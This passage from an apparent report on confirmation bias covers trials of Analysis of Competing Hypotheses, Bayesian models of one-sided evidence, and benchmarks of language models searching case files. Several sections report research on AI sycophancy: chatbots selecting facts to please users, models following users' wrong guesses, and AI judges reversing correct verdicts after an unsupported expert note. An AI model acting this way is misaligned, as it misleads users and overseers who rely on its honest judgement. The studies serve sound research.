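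The two methods disagree because the count ignores the insurance. The insurance is the strongest evidence in the file against anyone, but it is rated +2 for the owner and 0 for the others, and neither rating affects the total. A stricter detective might rate it −1 for the employee and the stranger, because it would be a coincidence if either of them were guilty. The owner and the stranger would then be tied. The method can't settle which rating is right because, as Mandel and colleagues complain, it never defines "consistent".

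Now suppose the camera's clock was wrong and the van was making an ordinary delivery on another day. Without that row, the count is 0 for the employee, 0 for the stranger and −1 for the owner, which moves the employee from last place to joint first. Under likelihood ratios, the employee draws level with the owner instead, at about 45% each, and the stranger falls to 9%. Both methods show that the result depended on the van, which is what the sixth step is meant to reveal. But the count still puts the stranger in joint first place, although no evidence supports him. A vague hypothesis does well under this rule because it predicts so little that hardly any evidence can contradict it.

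Multiplying the ratios has its own weaknesses. The detective must put numbers on guesses, estimate how likely each explanation was before the evidence came in, and assume that the items of evidence are independent of each other for any given culprit. If the employee's angry message had been about the owner's plans to raise the insurance, the two items would be related, and counting both at full strength would be a mistake. The ratios at least make these assumptions visible, so a colleague can dispute them.

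The coarse scale can also lead analysts who agree about the evidence to different conclusions. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and that three items count more strongly against hypothesis B. All three give A a total of −5. An analyst who readily uses −2 gives it to all three items against B, for a total of −6, and so prefers A. One who uses −2 for only two of those items gives B −5, which ties the hypotheses. One who reserves −2 for extreme cases gives B −3 and prefers B.

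### What the trials found

Cheikes and colleagues ran the first trial designed to test whether ACH reduces confirmation bias. Lehner and colleagues published it as a journal article in 2008. The participants were 24 employees of a research company, 12 of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. They studied the 1989 explosion that wrecked a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa. Nobody has conclusively established its cause. The three hypotheses were that a crewman had rammed the powder bags in too hard, that friction had caused a spark, and that the gun captain had planted a device. Participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four batches and divided 100 points among the hypotheses after each batch. Half of them had a short tutorial in ACH and filled in a matrix as they read.

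People rated new evidence as more favourable to a hypothesis if they already had more confidence in that hypothesis. Only 14 of 984 ratings of diagnostic items went in the opposite direction from the researchers' own. The bias was in how strongly people rated the evidence, as when someone gave +2 to evidence for a favoured explanation and +1 to equally good evidence for another.

ACH did not significantly reduce this bias in the group as a whole. Among people with no experience as analysts, the correlation between prior confidence and later ratings was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without it. Among the experienced analysts it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without, a difference that could easily be chance. The method therefore seemed to help beginners but not the professionals it was designed for, who had shown less bias to start with. The result for beginners is encouraging but tentative. That comparison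 involved seven people with ACH and five without, and the statistical test treated each person's nine correlated sets of ratings as separate observations. The ACH group also rated evidence as it arrived, while the others rated it all at the end.

Mandel and colleagues tested accuracy directly, with 50 British intelligence analysts who had 14 months of experience on average. Half took their organisation's ACH course before the experiment and half afterwards. The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language or having a job, were in each tribe. If the characteristics were assumed to be independent within each tribe, the correct probabilities could be calculated as 46% for the Conda tribe, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda.

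The ACH group was no more accurate than the control group. Its probabilities were off by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the control group and 33 for random numbers. The difference between the two groups of analysts was not statistically significant. ACH did not help analysts rank the tribes correctly either.

Coherence was poor in both groups and looked worse with ACH. The man had to belong to one of the four tribes, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their total averaged 154% in the control group and 177% in the ACH group. That difference could also be due to chance, as could a similar difference in the analysts' judgements of the probability that he came from a hostile tribe. However, errors in the overall level of the four probabilities made up 73% of the ACH group's inaccuracy and 50% of the control group's, and this difference was statistically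 significant. This is some evidence that ACH made judgements less coherent, but it comes from one task and 50 people.

Training in ACH did make analysts much better at recognising which characteristics were informative. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the control group. But within the ACH group, analysts who were better at this were hardly any more accurate in their final judgements. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the scoring rule is the cause, because it discards much of what analysts have just learned about the evidence.

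In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined the reasoning that the same analysts had also written out. The paper helps explain the experiment's result, but it is not a separate trial of whether the method works because it draws on the same experiment.

| What analysts did | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Took account of how diagnostic the evidence was | 80% | 32% |
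| Checked whether the conclusion would survive a change in assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Applied their scoring rule consistently | 4% | 44% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their earlier scoring | 64% | 100% |
| Chose the most probable tribe | 36% | 33% |

Some of the control group's figures are based on few people (the 44% is four analysts out of nine), because not all its members used a method the researchers could score. The neglect of population shares is a clearer failing, and it follows from the method, which has no step for considering them. A detective would make the same mistake by ignoring how common insurance fraud is compared with arson by strangers.

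Most of the trained analysts also ignored the central rule, which is to rely solely on inconsistent evidence. Only five of the 25 followed it, and 19 added up the evidence on both sides. Dhami and colleagues think this was the better strategy, since it uses more of the information. Even Britain's own handbook departs from the rule. Analysts following it rate how likely each piece of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, which is the right judgement for a likelihood ratio, but then add the scores together.

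In 2019, Martha Whitesmith of King's College London published a trial of the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office teaches to British intelligence analysts. She adapted the task from the intelligence on Iraq's weapons, using details from the US commission's report, and gave participants two hypotheses to choose between. ACH made no significant difference to how many participants showed confirmation bias or to how many were swayed by the order of the information. Their judgements of whether information was credible depended most on whether they thought someone might be lying. Because the groups were small, the trial had about a 78% chance of detecting a large effect and a 45% chance of detecting a medium one, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

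Two studies have tested ACH on legal cases. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), participants preferred questions that might clear the suspect whether or not they used ACH, so there was no bias for the method to reduce. Those given ACH also failed to apply it properly. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) did find a bias. In that study, 159 people who knew about credibility assessment read a summary of a child abuse case and were told that they had been hired by the defence, the alleged victim's lawyers or the court. Those hired by the defence emphasised evidence that undermined the child's statement more than those hired by the alleged victim's lawyers did. Using ACH did not significantly change which evidence people emphasised. However, the control group followed standard German practice,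 which already requires experts to test alternative hypotheses, so the study measured only what the ACH matrix adds to that practice.

Wilcox and Mandel reviewed six experiments in *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024). They concluded that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve the quality of judgements and may even reduce it, although parts of it might help. They advised agencies not to make it compulsory. Mandel had worked on several of the reviewed studies, but Whitesmith and the German researchers also found no benefit.

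### The defenders' replies

Supporters of ACH argue that it leaves a record, so a supervisor can see which hypotheses an analyst considered, how they rated each item of evidence and where a colleague would disagree. A sheet showing how the detectives had scored the times the Jessops first gave against each suspect would have been very useful to Guy Paul Morin's defence lawyers.

The trials only partly address this argument. Dhami and colleagues found that nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH reached a final conclusion that did not match their matrix, so a reader who relied on the matrix to explain the conclusion would often have been misled. But an auditor who compared the two would have noticed the mismatch and might have sent the analysis back. None of these experiments included an auditor, so they do not show whether reviewing the matrix catches mistakes that reviewing an ordinary report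 would miss. The same question now arises for matrices that language models fill in.

Another reply is that laboratory tasks leave out teamwork. Heuer argued in 2007 that a shared matrix helps colleagues understand why they disagree and makes the disagreement less personal. The main trials did not test this, because participants worked alone. Dhami and colleagues cite an experiment by Gregorio Convertino and colleagues in which nine groups of three students used a collaborative version of ACH. Confirmation bias persisted in all the groups and was stronger in those whose members began with similar beliefs. Because every group used ACH, the experiment cannot show whether they would have done worse without it. It suggests that the choice of colleagues matters, as Heuer's first step implies.

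Defenders also object that real intelligence work does not resemble a puzzle about tribes with exact percentages. Mandel and colleagues agree, but see no reason to expect a method that fails on an easy problem to succeed on an ambiguous one. Whitesmith's meta-analysis, *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, gives them some support, as it found no compelling evidence that confirmation bias works differently in intelligence analysis than elsewhere.

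Easy problems may still hide the method's main benefit. The instructions in the tribe experiment named all four tribes, and 48 of the 50 analysts considered them all. The researchers also supplied the hypotheses in the USS Iowa experiment. These trials tested how people weigh explanations they are given, whereas Morin's detectives had only one explanation they took seriously. A trial in which participants had to think of the owner and the stranger themselves would test the method's first step more fairly, and perhaps be more useful for police work.

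Mandel and his co-authors often heard from people in the profession that agencies had to do something and had nothing to lose by using ACH. Their experiment suggests that agencies could instead correct analysts' probabilities and average them. The researchers first adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% become 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This alone reduced the average error from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging the corrected figures across all 50 analysts reduced it to 9, and most of the gain from averaging came with groups of just three.

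The reduction in error is less impressive than it sounds, since averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount. But averaging the analysts' judgements also brought the tribes closer to the right order, which averaging random numbers did not do. The approach depends on analysts making their judgements separately, which the FBI examiners in the Mayfield case did not do. It also cannot add a hypothesis that none of the analysts considered.

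### What US analysts must do

The 2004 law also required the new Director of National Intelligence to make someone responsible for the quality of analysis. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) sets out the resulting rules, which are in Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive's five general standards require analysis to be objective, independent of politics, timely, based on all available sources, and in line with nine more detailed tradecraft standards.

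The fourth of those nine standards requires analysis of alternatives, which the directive defines as "the systematic evaluation of differing hypotheses to explain events or phenomena", along with exploring near-term outcomes and possible futures. Analysts must give the assumptions behind each alternative and, where appropriate, say what would make it more or less likely. The third standard requires them to distinguish what their sources report from their own assumptions and conclusions. If the whole argument depends on an assumption, they must state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong. An analyst who did this for Iraq in 2002 would have had to state that the case depended on Saddam Hussein hiding his weapons, and explain what the empty sites would mean if he had none.

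An analyst can meet the standard on alternatives without drawing a matrix, so the disappointing trials of ACH are not evidence against the standard. They do suggest that a completed matrix is poor proof that an analyst has met it. McMahon, a US government analyst, argues that an AI tool used for this work would have to explain why each alternative was less persuasive and where it was weak. Researchers have begun to grade language models against the directive. The general standard on using all available sources may be harder for an AI tool to meet, because a narrow search can miss evidence like the van.

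## Why selected evidence produces false confidence

A narrow search can leave out evidence like the van, and it can also make a detective surer of the first theory. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that even an unbiased person who weighs every fact correctly can become surer in this way, just by being wrong about how the assistant chose the facts.

### Two suspects and three true items

Suppose a detective thinks there is a 60% chance that suspect A committed a burglary and a 40% chance that suspect B did. The long case file contains evidence against each of them. The detective tells an assistant that A looks guilty and asks for the evidence. The assistant returns three true items, each twice as probable if A is guilty as if B is.

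The detective follows Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds on a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. The odds that A is guilty start at 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. Each item doubles them, to 3, 6 and then 12 to 1, so the detective's confidence rises to 75%, 86% and then 92%.

That would be correct if the three items were a random sample of the file. But the assistant looked only for items that pointed to A, and in a long file it would have found three even if B were the burglar. Finding them therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and the detective's confidence should stay at 60%.

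### What happens across many users

In Batista and Griffiths's model, the assistant is slightly less one-sided. It produces examples as if the user's hypothesis were true, so an example occasionally counts against that hypothesis. The user states one hypothesis, chosen with a probability equal to their belief in it, and treats the assistant's reply as independent evidence about the world.

Suppose 150 detectives have read the same opening pages, and each thinks there is a 60% chance that A is guilty and a 40% chance that B is. Under the model's assumption, 90 of them name A and 60 name B. Suppose also that two-thirds of the items of evidence in such cases point to the guilty person and one-third to the other, so each item's likelihood ratio is again 2. The assistant gives each detective one item.

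| Suspect the detective named | Item points to A | Item points to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 80 | 70 | 150 |

The 80 detectives who received an item pointing to A now think there is a 75% chance that A is guilty, and the other 70 have lowered their estimate to 43%. The average across all 150 is still 60%, and it would be 60% whichever suspect was guilty, because the assistant's replies depended only on what the detectives typed.

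In the table, 60 of the 80 detectives who saw an item pointing to A had named A, which is 75%. This is the chance that the assistant was working from A's name. A detective who becomes 75% confident that A is guilty has mistaken it for the chance of guilt.

The general proof has the same structure. Let p(h) be the user's belief in hypothesis h, and p(d|h) the probability of seeing example d if h is true. After seeing d, the user's belief in h becomes p(d|h)p(h) divided by the sum of p(d|h′)p(h′) over every hypothesis h′. That sum is also the probability that the assistant produces d, averaged over the hypotheses that users might state. The average new belief is the new belief after each example times the probability of that example, added up over all possible examples. The probability cancels the denominator, leaving p(d|h)p(h), which adds up to p(h), the original belief. The same argument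 applies to every later example.

An impartial assistant that drew items from the real case would move the detectives' average belief toward the truth. After one item, their average belief in A would rise to 64% if A were guilty and fall to 54% if B were. With enough items, belief would settle on whichever hypothesis best predicted the evidence.

With the one-sided assistant, the detectives' average confidence in A stays at 60%, but individual detectives become more certain of one theory. After 30 replies, a detective who keeps naming A will typically have seen 20 items pointing to A and 10 pointing to B. Each of the ten extra items doubles the odds in favour of A, raising them from 1.5:1 to about 1,500:1. A detective who keeps naming B will by then have odds of nearly 700:1 in favour of B. Eventually 90 detectives will be practically certain of A and 60 of B, though none will have learned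 anything about the burglary.

The average stays constant only because these imaginary detectives name suspects in proportion to their beliefs. Real detectives who had read the same file would probably all name the more likely suspect. Their average belief in A would then rise towards certainty too, whether or not A was guilty.

### How to update when the selection rule is known

A detective who knows how the assistant chose its items should compare how probable its whole reply would be if A were guilty with how probable it would be if B were. These probabilities depend on what the assistant was looking for and how much material it had to search. The table uses the earlier assumption that two-thirds of items point to the guilty person.

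| How the assistant came to return three items pointing to A | Warranted belief in A |
|---|---|
| It picked three items at random | 92% |
| It looked for three items against A in a file of 10 | 68% |
| It looked for three items against A in a file of 20 | 60% |
| It looked for every item against A in a file of 10 and found only three | 9% |

In a file of 20 items, the assistant would find at least three against A about 98% of the time even if B were guilty, so finding them is almost no evidence against A. In a file of 10, it would find three only 70% of the time if B were guilty, compared with almost always if A were, so finding them is weak evidence against A. In the last row, the other seven items must all point to B. B therefore has four more items than A, and each of those four halves the odds that A is guilty.

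A request to "summarise the evidence against this suspect" resembles the last row, because it covers all of that evidence. Finding only three items could then be a good reason to doubt A's guilt, but the detective would realise this only after learning how much else was in the file and whom it pointed to. An assistant could help by reporting how many items it had searched and how many pointed elsewhere.

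### Assistants that only tell the truth

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a similar process to explain how some chatbot users become convinced of outlandish ideas. The simulated user initially considered two hypotheses equally likely and stated an opinion in each of 100 rounds. In each round, the chatbot had two facts it could mention, each with a 60% chance of favouring the true hypothesis. The researchers varied how often the chatbot chose the reply that best supported the user's opinion. They ran 10,000 conversations at each setting and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false hypothesis.

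When the chatbot always tried to please and could invent facts, half of the users reached false certainty. Restricting it to true facts made false certainty less common. But even when the truthful chatbot selected facts to please the user in only 10% of its replies, false certainty was still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

The researchers also simulated users who knew the chatbot might be slanted and estimated the slant from its replies. These users did much better but could still be misled, more so by a slanted chatbot that stuck to true facts than by one that invented them. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selection is harder to detect when every fact is true. They compare the result with one from economics, in which a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even though the judge fully understands the prosecutor's strategy. The remaining risk was small, since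 someone who allows correctly for the slant will rarely become 99% sure of something false.

### The experiment with 557 people

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people recruited online, using a version of Wason's number puzzle in which an AI assistant, not the participant, chose the examples. The hidden rule was "three even numbers". Everyone first saw 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. The assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat, then showed them two more triples, one at a time, and they guessed and rated again after each.

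The researchers gave the assistant different instructions for each of five groups.

| What the assistant did | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random triples of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Showed triples that broke the participant's guess, such as 2, 8, 14 for "increasing by two" | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant's thinking, with no instructions on choosing triples | 11.8% |
| Showed triples that fitted the guess, such as 8, 10, 12 | 8.4% |
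| Ran the puzzle in its default manner | 5.9% |

Average confidence rose by 9.5 points among people who saw confirming triples and by 5.4 points among those who used the default chatbot. It fell by 20.6 points among those who saw disconfirming triples and by 56.8 points among those who saw random ones. Most of the 56.8-point drop was justified, because about 70% of the people who saw random triples still had the wrong rule at the end. Among users of the default chatbot, 94% had the wrong rule, yet on average they finished more confident than they began.

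The results for confidence are firmer than those for finding the rule. Success rates did not differ significantly between people who saw confirming triples and people who saw disconfirming ones. Users of the default chatbot did worse than people who saw disconfirming triples, but the difference was barely significant on a one-sided test. The gap between the default chatbot and random triples was much larger and very unlikely to be due to chance.

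Batista and Griffiths also report that the default chatbot was statistically equivalent to the one they had told to confirm guesses. But they counted any difference in success rates within 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, and that margin is twice the default chatbot's own rate. The experiment cannot show why the default chatbot behaved as it did. They raise the possibility that it treated a stated guess as a request for supporting examples.

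About 16% of people assigned random triples dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those assigned confirming ones. People confused by the random triples may have been the most likely to leave, which would make that group's results look better than they should. Counting the missing 16% as failures would lower the group's success rate to roughly 25%, still about four times the rate for the default chatbot.

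A five-minute number puzzle is very different from a case file. Participants had nothing at stake and, unlike Wason's students, could not propose their own triples. A detective who doubts a summary can at least open the file and search it for B.

### Whether people allow for the slant

In the model, users don't know that the assistant is selecting evidence. Real users often have some idea, particularly if they asked for one side of a case. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, tested whether knowing this is enough to correct for it. Students read about six legal disputes and estimated how many of 20 jurors, who had read both sides' arguments, had voted for the plaintiff. Some students read only one side's arguments, and the researchers reminded them of this for every case. The arguments added no facts to the background that everyone had read, so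 these students could have guessed much of what the other side would say.

Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments estimated 12.3 votes on average, and those who read only the defendant's estimated 9.5. Students who read both sides estimated 11.3. Those who read one side were more confident, giving narrower ranges around their estimates, but they were no more accurate than students who read both. Those who read only the plaintiff's side were less accurate. When actors presented longer arguments on video, the gap between the plaintiff-only and defendant-only groups grew from about three votes to five. The bias was greatest when both sides had strong arguments, which is when a second look at a case would matter most.

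In a further experiment, Brenner and colleagues asked some students, before they gave an estimate, whether they expected the other side's arguments to be stronger or weaker. This simple question reduced the gap from 7.1 votes to 2.7, so most of the bias seems to have come from not thinking about the other side at all. Enke reports something similar in *What You See Is All There Is*. In experiments where people saw only some of the available information, a substantial share took the average of what they saw as the average of everything.

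A large experiment with chatbots suggests the opposite. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money or how much tax someone owed. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first discussed the question with a chatbot for a few minutes. Of the considerations the chatbot raised, 62% favoured the user's leaning. But talking to it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by about a fifth, and it made answers more accurate where there was a correct one. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the gap to widen.

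When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be more supportive, 77% of its considerations favoured the user's leaning. The gap then barely narrowed, but it still did not widen. They also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, all of which gave more support than opposition, though about three-quarters were less slanted than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment.

The researchers offer a model in which users correct for the slant they expect. Suppose an adviser always adds five to its honest estimate when the client hopes for a high figure. A client who knows this can subtract five and learn as much as from an honest adviser, so only an unexpected slant misleads. Consistent with this model, talking to the chatbot narrowed the gap more among people who used AI at least weekly. But regular users may differ from others in many ways, and the researchers did not directly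 test whether anyone corrected for slant.

How much the assistant leaves out may explain the conflict with Batista and Griffiths's results. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot gave 38% of its considerations to the other side, whereas the burglary detective heard nothing about B. A client can correct a number for a known slant, but a detective cannot work out from three items about A what the file contains about B. Knowing the selection rule would bring the detective back from 92% to 60%, but getting any closer to the truth would require the missing evidence.

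### How far the model applies to casework

Batista and Griffiths's model fits best when an assistant summarizes a long file accurately but focuses on one suspect, and a reader mistakes the summary for an overview of the whole file. A prosecutor who receives the summary from a detective, for example, might not know that the request named only that suspect, and so might see no reason to discount what it contains.

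In the model, the assistant never runs out of new examples. A real file contains a limited amount of evidence against A, and once the assistant has returned all of it, further answers can only repeat it. Repetition should not change anyone's mind, but a detective could easily count the same phone record twice if the assistant described it in different words.

Reading the whole file would correct a one-sided summary if the file itself were balanced. A balanced file is less likely if the assistant also suggests what to investigate next. A detective who follows its suggestions about A will add more evidence about A, and a later reader who reads every page will find little about B.

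Courts have another safeguard, because the other side can select evidence too. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, modelled a civil trial in which the jury has a prior bias and wrongly treats the evidence it hears as a random sample. If both parties choose to produce evidence, the modelled jury still reaches the decision that full information would support. In a criminal case, the defence may come in only after the police have finished investigating, and it may not have the means to pursue a lead they ignored. An intelligence assessment usually has no opposing party. Someone appealing against a benefits decision without a lawyer is unlikely to search the agency's records for what a summary left out.

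## How language models search for and weigh evidence

A language model could search those records in minutes. This would help the person appealing only if the model looked for evidence against the agency's decision and weighed it properly. Researchers have tested both abilities on problems with known answers, using scripted prompts instead of real users.

### Choosing what to test

*Failing to Falsify* (April 2026) adapts Wason's number puzzle for language models. Each game has its own starting numbers and hidden rule, such as "all odd" or "descending". For 45 rounds, the model alternates between guessing the rule and testing three numbers of its choice. The starting numbers always fit four rules, so the first guess is usually wrong. Each model played 80 games. A game counted as a success if the model stated the right rule at any point, even if it later abandoned that rule.

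To measure confirmation bias, the researchers divided the number of incompatible tests by the number of compatible ones. A test is compatible if it fits the model's current guess. If the guess is "all prime", the triple 7, 5, 3 is compatible and 8, 6, 4 is incompatible. Among Wason's students, those who got the rule right at the first announcement had an average ratio of 1.79, and the rest averaged 0.24.

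The researchers tested eight models, three of them in two modes, for a total of eleven configurations. In reasoning mode, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The table shows each configuration's ratio and success rate with ordinary instructions, then its success rate with each of two instructions taken from research on people.

| Model | Ratio | Success | With "think in opposites" | With "two rules" |
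|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without reasoning** | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.72 | 23% | 29% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.50 | 33% | 36% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.37 | 21% | 38% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 11% | 16% | 14% |
| **With reasoning** | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 21% | 36% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.19 | 34% | 48% | 58% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.14 | 41% | 61% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.32 | 35% | 46% | 50% |
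| QwQ-32B | 0.36 | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.66 | 73% | 78% | 78% |

Every configuration ran more compatible tests than incompatible ones. With ordinary instructions, GPT-4o succeeded only in games where its first guess was right, so its tests never led it to the rule.

Higher ratios were associated with more success overall, but reasoning mode made all three Qwen3 models more successful while making their tests more one-sided. Compatible tests can still expose a wrong guess, as Klayman and Ha showed, and a model that reasons may make better use of the answers it gets. The ratio is therefore an imperfect guide to how well a model investigates.

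The "think in opposites" instruction tells the model to pick a feature of the last example and try numbers with the opposite feature. The "two rules" instruction uses the DAX and MED version of the puzzle, which had helped people a lot. According to the paper's abstract, such instructions raised average success from 42% to 56%, but those figures match only the six reasoning configurations. Across all eleven configurations, the average rose from about 32% to 39%. When models ran without reasoning, the "two rules" instruction lowered Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 10% and Qwen3-14B's from 23% to 13%, and Llama won one game fewer.

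The researchers also tried to build the habit into the models by fine-tuning them, or training them further on selected examples. They trained Qwen3 models to imitate tests chosen under the "think in opposites" instruction, without showing them the instruction. The smallest model nearly tripled its success rate when trained on the largest model's examples. Models trained on their own examples also improved at a different puzzle, working out which objects switch on a machine, although giving them the instruction directly helped more.

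Some of the benefit carried over to competition mathematics. When the researchers told the small model that its answer was wrong and let it retry up to five times, the fine-tuned version solved 60% of the problems on a 2025 exam, compared with 33% before fine-tuning. The larger model's rise from 73% to 80% could be chance. Detectives rarely have anyone to tell them that their answer is wrong, so this result may not help much with casework.

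### Searching with an answer in mind

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested newer models on a task that more closely resembled searching a case file. They wrote 200 small collections of documents about fictional people and asked questions such as who had written a set of tables. In each collection, three records from the time named the true author and three later records named someone else. The model could search or open documents up to eight times in total before answering.

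In some trials the user added a wrong guess, said they weren't sure, and asked the model to check. The table shows how much this lowered each model's accuracy. It also shows how often each model found and opened at least one document supporting the right answer, first without the guess and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Found contrary evidence | Opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
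| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76% → 21% | 76% → 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 76% → 35% | 76% → 33% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34 | 76% → 66% | 58% → 26% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 76% → 75% | 75% → 68% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 76% → 75% | 76% → 74% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75% → 75% | 75% → 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None detected | 76% → 76% | 74% → 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None detected | 80% → 81% | 77% → 78% |
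| Claude Opus 5 | None detected | 77% → 79% | 77% → 77% |

OpenAI's two GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Sol, went wrong at the search stage. When the user offered a guess, the guessed name appeared in 79% of Luna's searches, compared with 14% when the user offered none, and the search tool returned documents that contained that name. Sol never adopted the user's wrong answer in the 66 trials where it opened a document supporting the right one. Because the tool matched words, Xiao and Yu could not tell whether the models favoured the guess or merely repeated the name, but a police database that matches names would create the same problem.

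Other models failed at later steps. Qwen3-Next usually found the contrary evidence but often didn't open it. MiniMax opened it in most trials but still followed the user's guess in about 45% of them, by a rough measure that counts wrong answers mentioning the suggested name.

These differences affect which remedy works. Telling the models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis restored 40 of the 42 points of accuracy Sol had lost and 30 of Luna's 43.5. The same instruction made MiniMax open contrary evidence more often, but its accuracy fell by another 10.5 points. Telling models to read a source for each candidate they had seen helped Sol and Luna less, probably because their searches often turned up only one candidate.

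When the user's guess was right, Luna's accuracy rose by 30.5 points. A detective whose first theory is usually correct would therefore think such a model was very good at checking theories, and would have little reason to distrust it when a theory was wrong.

The order of search results still affected the Claude models that resisted the guess. In another experiment, Xiao and Yu limited the models to three searches or document openings and swapped two documents on the first page of results. Putting the misleading document first instead of the accurate one raised the rate of wrong answers by 26 percentage points for Opus 5 and 45.5 for Sol. Opus 5 opened the accurate document in 58 of 200 trials and gave no wrong answers in those 58. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, its order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten models.

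Earlier searches also influenced later ones. Xiao and Yu gave models a record of ten searches that had either followed a false trail or been irrelevant. Opus 5 was 15 points less likely to switch to a productive line of search after the false trail than after the irrelevant searches. Describing the searches as the model's own or as another assistant's made no detectable difference. An assistant that takes over a detective's search history could therefore continue down the same false trail.

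### Changing a conclusion

Finding contrary evidence helps only if it can change the conclusion. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested nine models on general rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly, but penguins don't", using invented words so that the models could not rely on memory. The models were given new facts one at a time and asked after each one whether a certain conclusion still held.

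On one type of problem, GPT-5.1 answered correctly about 97% of the time when a new fact supported the conclusion it had just accepted, but only 3.5% of the time when the fact overturned it. Nearly all the models showed a gap in the same direction. Some of them had correctly identified how the new fact affected the conclusion. GPT-5-mini, for example, labelled 95% of the overturning facts as weakening the conclusion, but changed its answer correctly in only 20% of those cases.

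The test cannot show that this is confirmation bias, because a model that simply repeated "yes" would produce the same gap. Whatever the cause, an assistant working for a detective could note that a new alibi weakens the case against the suspect and still name him in the conclusion of its report.

Letting a model check the facts itself doesn't solve the problem either. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, November 2026) studied AI "judges", models that grade whether another AI system has completed a task. The judges could run code, query databases and open files. After a judge reached a verdict, the researchers ran it again with a note claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict.

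| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy if only correct verdicts are challenged | Accuracy if every verdict is challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 | 50.5% | 62.8% |

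The figures in the last column are higher because the note sometimes corrected a wrong verdict. For Sonnet 4.6, the note corrected about as many verdicts as it made wrong. Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate when the note challenged only its correct verdicts.

In one task, an AI system had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there, both with and without the note. When the note was included, the judge acknowledged strong evidence of success but still failed the work, deferring to the expert. A panel of three models classified about three-quarters of Opus 4.7's overturned verdicts and two-thirds of Sonnet 4.6's as cases like this, where the judge reached the right conclusion and then reversed it. Opus 4.7 was on the panel, so the exact shares deserve some caution. The two smaller judges more often invented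 evidence or stopped looking too early.

An honest expert's opinion is evidence, so deferring to it can be reasonable. Deference was harder to justify here because the judges could inspect the work directly and the note gave no reasons. The later FBI examiners in the Mayfield case were in a similar position. The expert's note overturned 26% of correct verdicts, and even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned 8%.

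The wording of the note also mattered in a related experiment, where Sonnet 4.6 had to say which types of error a piece of work contained. A note stating that the errors were present raised the number it reported by 46% to 65% of the maximum possible increase, depending on the phrasing, compared with 22% to 24% for a note asking it to verify whether they were present. Asking an assistant to check a suspicion therefore seems safer than stating the suspicion as fact, though asking still influences the answer.

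The best of the four remedies Brown and colleagues tried was a one-line warning to the judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable. With the warning, the share of Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts that the note overturned fell by more than two-thirds, but the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%. An assistant that ignored every earlier opinion would lose some good advice. The main experiment compared judges with and without the note, and it shows that the note influences them even when they use tools to check. It does not show how much checking reduces that influence, because it did not compare judges with and without tools.

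### Analysing data for a desired result

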